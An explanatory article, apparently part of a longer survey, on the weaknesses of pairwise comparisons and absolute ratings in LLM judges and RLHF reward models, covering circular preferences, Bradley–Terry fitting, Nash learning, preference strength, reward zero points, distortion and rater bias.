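GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rates of circular preferences without ties don't show that it judges well. Position affected at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions, and averaging the two orders left most of its preferences near 50%. The researchers suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, then led it to rank the answers consistently, because a judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a circle.

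For the three closest models with the tie rule, asking the judge to reason before its verdict raised the number of instructions with violations from 68 to 153, although swapping the order changed fewer verdicts. A judge that explains its choice may use different reasons for different pairs, which is how the rule at the start of this section produced a circle. Giving the judge a checklist for each instruction lowered the count only slightly, from 68 to 64.

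When the researchers averaged over all the instructions, they no longer found any circles among 20 models, where one model beat a second, the second beat a third and the third beat the first. A circle appeared when they used a single verdict per pair, with the answers in random order. Smaller mismatches remained in the averaged results. GPT-4-Turbo's answers won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. Bradley–Terry would therefore predict that GPT-4-Turbo wins 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

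### Why larger sets give larger numbers

Some studies report much higher rates because they count something else. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, tested judges on sets of four or five answers and counted a set if any three of its answers broke transitivity. These were the results when the judges saw each pair in both orders and a changed verdict counted as a tie:

| Judge | Sets of four | Sets of five |
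|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 32.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 24.3% |

A set of four answers contains four groups of three, and a set of five contains ten, so larger sets have more chances to break transitivity. The largest Llama's rate of 7.2% for sets of four could mean that as few as 1.8% of groups of three broke it.

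Most of these violations also involved ties. Wang and colleagues call some of them "circular". In the rest, which were more common, two ties should have implied a third but didn't. Even the circular type includes cases where A beats B, B beats C, and C ties with A.

As a remedy, they add up the judge's probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie across the two orders and record the most likely result, instead of recording a tie whenever the verdict changes. For the largest Llama, this reduced the share of sets of five with violations from 15.2% to 4.4%. Part of the improvement is almost automatic, because the method produces fewer ties and most violations require a tie. But agreement with human-checked verdicts also rose, from 80.4% to 81.6% for that judge and from 72.1% to 78.9% for the smallest.

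A model trained to reason did worse here as well. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B broke transitivity in 44.6% of sets of four, more than twice the rate of Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge, but a result from one such model isn't enough to tell whether reasoning itself is the cause.

Another weakness of counting circles is that a single odd choice can create one circle or many. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with a ranking of 102 items. A verdict that reverses two items two places apart creates one circle, while a verdict that reverses the first and last items creates 100.

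Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, avoid this by counting the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Their test, Sage, has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge sees each of the 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. In the hard version, one model wrote all six answers.

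The number of changes a judge's verdicts need mostly reflects position bias and random variation. In the hard version, the best of the 13 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, needed an average of 4.1 changes per question. Its two verdicts on a pair disagreed for 25% of pairs, or 3.75 per question, and each of those pairs needs at least one change whatever the other verdicts are. That leaves about 0.3 changes per question for everything else, and the same calculation leaves between 0.2 and 0.9 for each of the 13 judges. Some circles could still be hidden among the pairs with conflicting verdicts.

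In a smaller test of the hard version, people's judgments needed 6.5 changes per question, about 5 of them because of conflicting verdicts. The remaining 1.5 is more than for any of the AI judges. However, Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so these results combine the judgments of a group. Even if each person was consistent, disagreement between them could explain the remainder, as in Condorcet's paradox.

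Feng and colleagues attribute much of the judges' inconsistency to "situational preference", meaning that a judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. To test this, they had the judge write criteria once for each question and use them for every pair. Conflicts between the two orders fell by 16%, and the number of changes needed fell by 11%. This supports their explanation for the conflicts. But the drop in conflicts would itself be expected to reduce the changes needed by at least 11%, so the second result isn't separate evidence that fixed criteria prevent circles.

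All these judges date from 2025 or earlier. Lukassen and colleagues found that order had little effect on several newer LLM judges, so those judges may also produce fewer such violations, but that still needs a direct test.

### What Bradley–Terry does with a circle

A Bradley–Terry fit has to give each answer one score, so it can't represent a circle. The fitted scores are the ones for which each answer's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

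$$\sum_{j} n_{ij}\,P(i \text{ beats } j) = W_i$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between answers $i$ and $j$, and $W_i$ is the number of comparisons that answer $i$ won.

Suppose the judge with the 1-point rule compares each pair of X, Y and Z 100 times and picks the same winner each time. Each answer wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, so all three get the same score. The fitted model then predicts that each answer has a 50% chance of winning any comparison, although the judge's verdicts are completely predictable. The model would also give equal scores to three answers that the judge couldn't tell apart.

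If the developer collects fewer comparisons for one pair, the fit produces a ranking from the same circular preferences. Suppose there are still 100 comparisons of X with Y and 100 of Y with Z, but only 30 of Z with X. X now wins 100 of its 130 comparisons, Y wins 100 of 200, and Z wins 30 of 130. The fit puts X about 1 point above Y and Y about 1 point above Z. It gives X an 88% chance of beating Z, although Z won all 30 of their comparisons.

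If Y and Z are the undersampled pair instead, Z ranks first, then X, then Y. The judge's preferences are the same in both cases, so the developer has, probably unknowingly, chosen the winner by deciding which pairs to compare.

The data for a reward model rarely contain all three sides of a circle, because most answers are compared only once. But the same conflict can arise between kinds of answers. Under the 1-point rule, pairs close in accuracy train the reward model to score style higher, while pairs far apart train it to score accuracy higher. A developer who always compares several answers from the same model will collect mostly close pairs, and so may train a reward model that gives more weight to style, even though the judge puts accuracy first.

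### Learning the preferences without a score

Defenders of comparisons can reply that the circle is a problem only for methods that give each answer a single score. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind led by Rémi Munos proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which instead trains a model to take two answers and predict the chance that people prefer the first. This model can represent a circle because it doesn't have to derive its predictions from one score per answer.

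The method then looks for a policy, meaning a rule for how often to give each possible answer, that no other policy can beat more than half the time:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. If one answer beats every other answer, the policy always gives that answer. If three answers form a circle in which each always beats the next, as X, Y and Z do, the policy gives each one a third of the time, like a good player of rock, paper, scissors.

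The two methods' results differ more when the wins are uneven. Suppose X beats Y 90% of the time, Y beats Z 60% of the time, and Z beats X 70% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley–Terry ranks X first, because X wins 60% of its comparisons overall, against 55% for Z and 35% for Y. A model trained only to maximise the Bradley–Terry reward would always give X, even though X loses to Z 70% of the time.

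The equilibrium policy gives X one time in seven, Y two times in seven and Z four times in seven. Against a rival that always gives Z, it wins

$$\tfrac{1}{7}(0.3) + \tfrac{2}{7}(0.6) + \tfrac{4}{7}(0.5) = 0.5$$

and the result is the same against X or Y. Collecting extra comparisons of X and Y would make the estimate for that pair more precise without moving the equilibrium in X's favour, so the method also avoids the sampling problem.

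Nobody can search every possible policy. Munos and colleagues keep the trained model close to a reference model and train it against a blend of the two. Their preference model compares two answers at a time, so comparing every pair in a large group requires far more predictions than scoring each answer once.

Whether the mixture is good depends on what caused the circle. If three groups of users have the rankings in Condorcet's paradox, giving each group's favourite a third of the time is a fair compromise, and probably better than a reward that treats the answers as equal. But if the circle comes from a judge who ignores small errors, the policy gives the least accurate answer a third of the time. The policy also mixes the three answers equally when the circle comes from position bias, because the preference model learns the judge's verdicts and not the reasons for them. The guarantee also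 covers only how often the policy wins, not how bad its losing answers are.

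## What a win leaves out: how much better, and whether either answer is good

Nash learning can represent circular preferences, but like Bradley–Terry it learns only from which answer won. Developers can partly infer from the data how much better the winner was. It is much harder to tell whether the winner was any good without asking raters a different question.

### Strength inferred from agreement

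Bradley–Terry estimates how much better an answer is from how reliably it wins. Rearranging the formula gives the gap in hidden scores:

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{1 - P(A \text{ beats } B)}$$

Suppose two answers are identical except that one misspells a word, and 99% of labelers prefer the one without the mistake. The inferred gap between the answers is 4.6. Two other answers give opposite advice about whether to have an operation, and 60% of labelers prefer the first. The inferred gap is 0.4, though the choice matters far more. Inferring the size of a difference from how much people agree works if they disagree mainly because the difference is small. But people also disagree about important differences that are hard to judge, and agree about trivial ones because they are easy to see.

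Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that near-unanimous agreement can mislead too. Almost everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling error over one with it, and accurate health advice over dangerous advice, so the formula gives both improvements about the same gap.

Most answers also appear in only one comparison, so the reward model has to estimate the gap from similar pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes how this can work without labels of preference strength. Larger differences in quality produce more one-sided choices, and the network's built-in assumptions help it learn this pattern. The gaps between a trained reward model's scores therefore contain some information about strength, but only to the extent that people agree more when preferences are stronger. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026)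 raises the more basic doubt that, if people only ever compare answers, a true numerical reward may not exist beyond the order they give.

### A theorem about trade-offs

The strength of a preference matters because a developer often has to choose between improvements on different prompts. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units. Model B has better spelling and style on two other prompts, which is worth 0.2 units per prompt. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A is better by 99.6 units in total.

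Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that learns only from ordinal comparisons can always find the best available model. Their proof uses two models and two prompts, where each model gives the better answer to a different prompt. Two developers could agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would supply identical labels, so any such method would give both of them the same model, which would be the wrong choice for one of them.

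The theorem assumes one developer with consistent preferences over whole models, so it doesn't involve disagreement between labelers. It also treats each label as fixed, so win rates can't be used to infer how strong a preference is. It covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Comparing the two models as wholes would resolve the trade-off with a single ordinal judgment. The theorem doesn't show how often ordinal data lead to the wrong model in practice.

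Trade-offs between prompts occur in real training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the comparisons rose.

### Asking labelers what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labelers to put a price on the difference between two answers. Five labelers ranked pairs of answers and stated the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They gave more than 25,000 such judgments, some as multiples of a reference improvement instead of in money. One labeler gave a value of 6.34 to getting a full answer about data structures instead of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". Another pair, two accurate explanations of "nuclear family", got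 0.13. The labelers reported that stating a price took 6–10% longer than choosing alone.

Money has the advantage that $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a rating of 5 doesn't mean that an answer is five times as good as one rated 1. If $w$ is the stated amount for preferring answer $y'$ to answer $y$, training minimises

$$L = \big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

so a price of 3 teaches the model a gap of 3.

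These labels are still comparisons, because the labeler sees both answers and the price describes the difference between them. The problem Whitfill and Slocum identify therefore comes from recording only the winner, and a developer can fix it without giving up side-by-side comparison. But prices don't prevent the other effects of comparing, since a labeler who is too impressed by a confident tone may also offer too much for it.

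A model trained on prices predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. The prices must therefore contain information that the choices lack. But only the first model was trained to predict prices, so the result is weaker evidence that prices measure what matters.

Whitfill and Slocum then tested whether prices lead to better models. In the simplest test, labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for them to say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. The same labelers had supplied the prices, so they may have judged the models by adding up their own numbers. The researchers also piloted several versions of the test and expanded one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

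In a simulation, prices produced a 50% higher average reward than choices. The simulated prices were exact differences between a reward model's scores, so this test leaves out human error, as does Christiano and colleagues' comparison of exact scores with choices.

The most realistic test trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the human labels:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
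|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, all held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Preferred answer, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred answer, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged importance and separated substance from style. Prices hardly changed overall accuracy, but they raised it on substance and lowered it on style, as the theory predicts. However, both models' accuracy was close to chance, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures. The advantage on price-weighted pairs also ranged from 4 to 28 points, depending on how closely training kept the model to its starting point.

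A cheaper way to measure the strength of a preference is to use the "slightly better" or "much better" that many labelers already record. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticizes developers for mostly converting these labels into margins or weights by rule of thumb, and proposes a standard statistical model for ordered categories instead.

### The missing zero point

Even perfectly accurate prices wouldn't show whether either answer was good. Adding any constant $c(x)$ to the rewards of all answers to prompt $x$ leaves every predicted comparison unchanged:

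$$[r(x,y) + c(x)] - [r(x,y') + c(x)] = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$$

Suppose a reward model scores two good answers about boiling eggs at 6 and 5, and two useless answers about removing a wine stain at −5 and −6. Adding 11 to both stain scores would make those answers look as good as the egg answers. The model would fit the data exactly as well as before, because it would still predict that the better answer in each pair wins 73% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a raw reward score is not an absolute measurement, and recommends checking reward models on held-out comparisons and on the behaviour they produce.

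In practice, one network scores the answers to all prompts, so the levels aren't completely arbitrary. If refusals lose on many prompts, the network learns to give refusals low scores, even on a prompt where every answer is a refusal. But a property of the prompt alone, such as its difficulty, can't affect which answer wins, so comparisons can't correct any effect it has on the score. Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores so that labelers' own answers average zero, but this doesn't solve the problem because they apply the same shift to all prompts.

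### Why training usually survives without it

RLHF usually balances reward against a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if both models give every answer the same probability. For each prompt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

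where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so adding $c(x)$ to every reward raises this total by exactly $c(x)$, whatever the policy does. The best policy stays the same.

The solution makes the cancellation visible. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, a model free to choose any probabilities would end up with

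$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{z} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\,e^{r(x,z)/\lambda}}$$

Adding a constant to every answer's reward multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same number, so the probabilities don't change. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and $\lambda$ is 1, the trained model gives the better answer 73% of the time whether the rewards are 6 and 5 or −5 and −6. Best-of-n also picks the same answer in both cases.

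Whitfill and Slocum prove the corresponding result for choosing between whole models. Adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards never changes which model is better. Trade-offs across prompts therefore require a common unit, so that a gap of 5 on one prompt counts as much as gaps of 1 on five other prompts, but not a common zero.

Training can discard how much better one answer is than another, even if the reward model has learned it. GRPO, a widely used training method, generates several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's spread. With two answers, rewards of 6 and 5 become +1 and −1, and so do rewards of 9 and 1. *GOPO* (2026) uses only the rank of each answer, because the underlying labels were ordinal. This avoids relying on gaps that the data may not support, but it also prevents training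 from treating a vital correction differently from a cosmetic one.

### When a developer needs to know the level

The level matters when a developer has to decide whether an answer is good enough to show. Best-of-n returns an answer even if all n are bad. A chatbot needs a threshold to decide when to say "I don't know" or pass a difficult question to a person, but if the zero point moves, a threshold of 3 corresponds to different levels of quality on different prompts. Monitoring has the same problem. If the average reward falls after a product launch, the answers may have become worse, or users may be asking about topics with lower constants.

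Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix the zero point by letting labelers reject every answer. They give rejection a score of 0, so that with two answers

$$P(\text{choose } y_1) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{1 + e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

where the 1 stands for rejection. Two pairs with the same gap now produce different data:

| Scores of the two answers | First chosen | Second chosen | Both rejected |
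|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| −1 and −2 | 24% | 9% | 67% |

In both cases, the first answer beats the second 73% of the time when the labeler accepts one of them. Only the rejections show that the second pair is worse. A positive score means an answer is acceptable for its prompt. But labelers may be stricter about medicine than poetry, so equal scores on different prompts don't mean equal quality.

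Rho and Lee tested the idea on a very small language model that continued film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human labelers. An answer was acceptable if the classifier labeled it positive. As n rose from 1 to 32, best-of-n produced better answers on average, but the number of bad answers that the reward model accepted rose from 104 to 210. Taking the highest of many scores also favours answers that the reward model overrates. Generating the answers in two batches of 16, with a stricter threshold for larger samples, reduced the bad acceptances to 63. The reported percentages imply that the number of good answers accepted also fell by about a third.

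Some developers already record when neither answer is good, then discard that information. Rho and Lee point out that labelers for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could mark both answers as invalid, but the researchers removed those pairs before training.

### The same gap in personality tests

Psychologists have long faced this problem with forced-choice questionnaires, which ask people to pick the statement that describes them best. The format prevents people from claiming every virtue at once. In traditional scoring, each choice adds a point to the trait behind the chosen statement, so everyone's trait scores add up to the same total. Psychologists call such scores "ipsative" because they compare a person's traits with one another, not with other people's. Someone who is very diligent but even more sociable can get a lower score for diligence than someone who is moderately diligent and rather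 shy.

In 2011 Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares proposed the Thurstonian item response model as a partial fix. It applies Thurstone's model of choice to pairs of statements, assumes that each statement's appeal depends on the person's hidden traits, and estimates those traits from all the choices together.

The repair works best if the questionnaire mixes positive and negative statements. A choice between "I keep my desk tidy" and "I enjoy parties" depends on diligence minus sociability. If "I avoid parties" replaces the second statement, the choice depends on diligence plus sociability. The difference and the sum together determine the level of each trait. With only positive statements and few traits, the levels remain hard to estimate.

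Reward models have no direct equivalent of the negative statement. Both answers to a prompt share the same constant with the same sign, so it cancels in every same-prompt comparison, and collecting more of them doesn't help. Fixing this requires something that doesn't share the constant, such as Rho and Lee's option to reject both answers, or an answer to a different prompt.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

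A labeler could compare an answer about eggs with an answer about wine stains and say which better answers its own question. The result depends on the difference between the two prompts' constants. With enough of these comparisons linking the prompts, all prompts share one scale. One overall constant remains unknown, so the scale still has no natural zero, but a threshold that works on one prompt now has a similar meaning on others.

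Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason. They expect labelers to get more of them right, because two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often similar in quality, while answers to different prompts tend to be further apart. In one of their examples, quality follows a normal curve with a variance of 1 among answers to the same prompt, and labelers pick the better answer 67.5% of the time. If average quality also varied between prompts, with a variance of 3, their formula would give 77.8% for cross-prompt pairs. But part of that gain comes from knowing which prompt usually gets better answers, which doesn't help rank the answers to either prompt.

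Their experiments suggest that rankings improve anyway. They trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons of each kind and used the models to pick the best of 500 answers. Cross-prompt training gave better results across six language models and two data sets. It helped most when the answers to each prompt were similar, and did no clear harm when they varied.

These experiments don't test whether cross-prompt comparisons made scores comparable between prompts, because picking the best answer to one prompt doesn't depend on the overall level of that prompt's scores. The results also may not carry over to human labels, since another reward model supplied all the labels. It can put any two scores in order, but a person may find it hard to say whether a decent recipe is a better answer than a mediocre sonnet, and might just pick the more important topic.

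### When people value answers differently

If labelers disagree, a developer may have to weigh one person's strong preference against several other people's weak ones. The usual measure is average utility, where utility is a number for how much a person values an answer. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites the economist John Harsanyi's argument for this measure. Harsanyi argued that society must maximise the sum of individual utilities if it treats people alike, is indifferent whenever every individual is, and has preferences that, like those of individuals, satisfy the standard axioms for choices under risk.

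Comparisons don't determine average utility. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(a) - u(b))}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently people pick what they value more. Let $\beta$ be 10. About 32% of people value answer a at 1 and answer b at 0, and they practically always choose a. The other 68% value a at 0 and b at 0.1, and they choose b 73% of the time. Overall, a wins half of the comparisons, just as if nobody cared. Yet its average utility is 0.32, and b's is 0.07.

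This happens because the logistic curve levels off. The first group cares ten times as much as the second, but it can't choose its preferred answer more than 100% of the time. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem would disappear only if the chance of choosing an answer rose linearly with the difference in utility.

### How much average utility can be lost

Social-choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, call the size of this loss "distortion". It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility possible with full knowledge of people's utilities to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means the method may achieve only a fifth of what was possible.

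Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how low the distortion can go when each person makes one comparison. Their proof uses a population much like the one above, but with one answer of type a and a great many of type b. All win rates are 50%, so no method can find the valuable answer except by luck. However many people take part, no method can guarantee a distortion below

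$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

Nash learning achieves exactly this figure. For standard RLHF without a KL penalty, Gölz and colleagues could guarantee only the square of it:

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion, reached by Nash learning | Guaranteed limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
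| 10 | almost 100% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF's true worst case lies somewhere between the last two columns, and is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large.

More consistent judges make the problem worse because Bradley–Terry infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose against it. If people sometimes choose against a weak preference but rarely against a strong one, their errors reveal the difference. People who never err give no information about strength, and earlier theory gives even worse results for this case. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), even the best voting rules can have a distortion that grows with the number of options, and the number of possible answers to a prompt is practically unlimited.

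RLHF does worse than Nash learning because of how it combines votes. If a Bradley–Terry model can give each answer any score, it ranks answers by their average win rate against the answers they are compared with. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Borda rule, a voting method. The rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others dislike.

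With a KL penalty, the limit for RLHF no longer holds, and its distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues' construction has three answers. Let $\beta$ be 10 again. Nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but one person in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because of that small minority. If nearly all comparisons involve c, RLHF gives b a higher score than a. And if the reference model almost never writes c, the penalty keeps the trained model from writing it too. The trained model then writes b, which has an average utility of 0.0002, instead of a, which has an average utility of 0.1.

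For such a case to arise, most of the comparisons must involve an answer that the reference model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how badly RLHF can perform when the compared answers come from the reference model. Nash learning has the same guarantee whether or not they do.

The results also apply to leaderboards that fit Bradley–Terry scores to votes from people with different needs. The top model could in theory have a much lower average utility than another model on the list, and the gap can grow without limit if the site pairs models unevenly. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often.

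### Asking each person for more

One comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. This matters even more to a developer who cares about fairness as well as the average. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so a rule based on the product favours the first.

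Asking each person for two comparisons can separate such cases, because people with strong opposing preferences, unlike indifferent people, answer in consistent patterns. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person or a choice of the best of three can be enough to recover how preferences vary across the population. The time a person takes to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is. But the extra data help only if the method takes into account which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that the lower limit on distortion still applies to both RLHF and Nash learning when each person makes several comparisons.

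A developer can also give different people different answers. Nash learning's guarantee covers only the population as a whole, so a subgroup can do much worse. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that takes account of which groups each user belongs to, defined by traits such as age or expertise. The method matches the best possible guarantee for every group at once, even when groups overlap. It still needs only one comparison per person, but more people in total if some groups are small.

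They tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate one comparison per person. The worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving all four coffees equally often would also have been better for that group than Nash learning, with a distortion of 1.12. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 different personas, and the corresponding distortions were 1.07 with their method and 1.36 with Nash learning.

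These losses are much smaller than the theory allows. The simulated people in the main tests always chose the option they had rated higher, and for such people the worst-case distortion is unlimited. The theoretical figures describe the worst possible population, so a developer shouldn't expect losses that large on ordinary prompts. Brodkey and colleagues also had to treat the ratings as people's true utilities. If one coffee drinker's 4 means the same as another's 5, the average utilities are wrong, and so are the distortions calculated from them.

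## Errors of absolute ratings that comparisons reduce

Mismatched scales, like the coffee drinkers', are one of several errors that arise when people turn a judgment into a number. The case for comparisons is largely that they avoid these errors.

### Raters with private scales

Suppose a strict rater and a lenient rater score three answers about boiling an egg. They agree completely about how good the answers are, but the lenient rater scores each one 2 points higher.

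| Rater | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Lenient | 6 | 7 | 3 |

If both raters score all three answers, the averages are 5, 6 and 2, and the order is right. But developers often collect only one rating per answer. If the lenient rater scores A and the strict rater scores B, A gets a 6 and B gets a 5, even though either rater would have picked B in a direct comparison. A reward model trained on those scores learns to score A higher.

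In symbols, rater $j$ gives answer $i$ the score

$$s_{ij} = q_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the answer's quality, $b_j$ is the rater's personal offset and $e_{ij}$ is random error. When one rater judges two answers, the offset cancels:

$$s_{1j} - s_{2j} = q_1 - q_2 + e_{1j} - e_{2j}$$

When two raters score one answer each, the difference between their offsets (how far each tends to score above or below the average rater) affects which answer scores higher. If the answers are 1 point apart and offsets follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the two raters will put the answers in the wrong order 24% of the time, even if they make no other errors.

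Comparisons also work when raters use the scale in less regular ways. A rater who only gives scores from 3 to 5, or who saves 7 for a masterpiece, can still pick B over A if they think B is better. A developer can instead subtract each rater's average score from their ratings, but this corrects only a constant offset. It also removes real differences in quality if one rater happened to receive better answers.

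A constant offset matters less when a single LLM judge scores everything. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, score answers from five chatbot set-ups and compared its scores with GPT-5's. The small model's average scores were so far off that their 95% confidence intervals missed GPT-5's average in all 50 repetitions. But its uncorrected scores put 91% of pairs of set-ups in the right order.

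The researchers then corrected the scores using a sample of GPT-5's scores. This brought the accuracy of the ranking to 94% and made the confidence intervals about as accurate as they should be. But for a set-up instructed to give bad, confusing answers, the corrected scores were still 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, because the judge's leniency depended on what it was judging and the correction had been learned on ordinary answers.

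### Faults within one rater's scores

A labeler's offset can also drift, for example when they grow stricter over an afternoon. Comparing two answers cancels this drift in the same way as a constant offset, if the labeler judges both at about the same time.

Rating scales also have a top score. A labeler who has given a good answer 7 out of 7 can't score a better one higher. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect, and it probably affected Yagubyan's judges, whose average scores were above 9 out of 10. Even in the middle of a whole-number scale, a labeler has to give the same score to answers that differ slightly. A comparison has no top score, and the labeler can use it to record any difference they notice.

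Comparisons do less to reduce the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression spreads to every attribute. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely related than seemed plausible. A comparison cancels only the part of the effect that benefits both answers equally. A labeler who likes one answer's confident tone may rate it too highly for accuracy and clarity, and may also prefer it on both criteria in a comparison.

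Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how unsteady people's scores for AI answers can be by looking for cases where the same person had scored nearly identical material more than once. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers from 1 to 100, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 pairs. One person saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with the same greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

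People in PRISM see several answers at once, though, so some of this instability could come from contrast with the other answers rather than from absolute rating itself.

PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100, avoids that problem. Scores for similar requests differed by at least 15 points in 35.7% of 673 pairs. But four of the seven pairs of requests weren't equivalent, so raters had a reason to score them differently. On the three equivalent pairs, 29.2% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points, and 16.7% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

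Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the inconsistency biases ratings in one direction. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average, and excluding inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. A ceiling effect may explain part of this gap in ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Excluding raters at random would also have changed some verdicts.

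These findings don't show that comparisons are more consistent than ratings. People also change their minds when they repeat comparisons, as the specialists in Chinese painting did on 7–22% of pairs, and a 15-point shift in a score doesn't necessarily change which answer scores higher.

Some changes in a rater would distort comparisons as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stress during labeling could change which answers people prefer, but they have no data on it yet. Comparison would remove the effect if stress lowered every score by 10 points, but not if it made labelers favour soothing answers. Averaging over more labelers wouldn't remove that bias either if they all worked under the same conditions.

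### Seven tasks, scored and compared

In a 2014 study, Shah and colleagues tested whether people are more accurate when they compare items. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 online workers and randomly assigned each worker to score items one at a time or choose between two items. Workers estimated the areas of circles, people's ages, distances between cities, the number of spelling mistakes in a paragraph and the pitch of piano notes. They also judged advertising taglines and image search results.

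The researchers turned the scores into choices by checking which of two consecutive items a worker had scored higher, and counted a tie as half an error. Taglines and search results have no right answer, so for those tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, published a later version of the study with different figures:

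| Task | Compared, 2014 | Scored, 2014 | Compared, 2015 | Scored, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| City distances | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
| Search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

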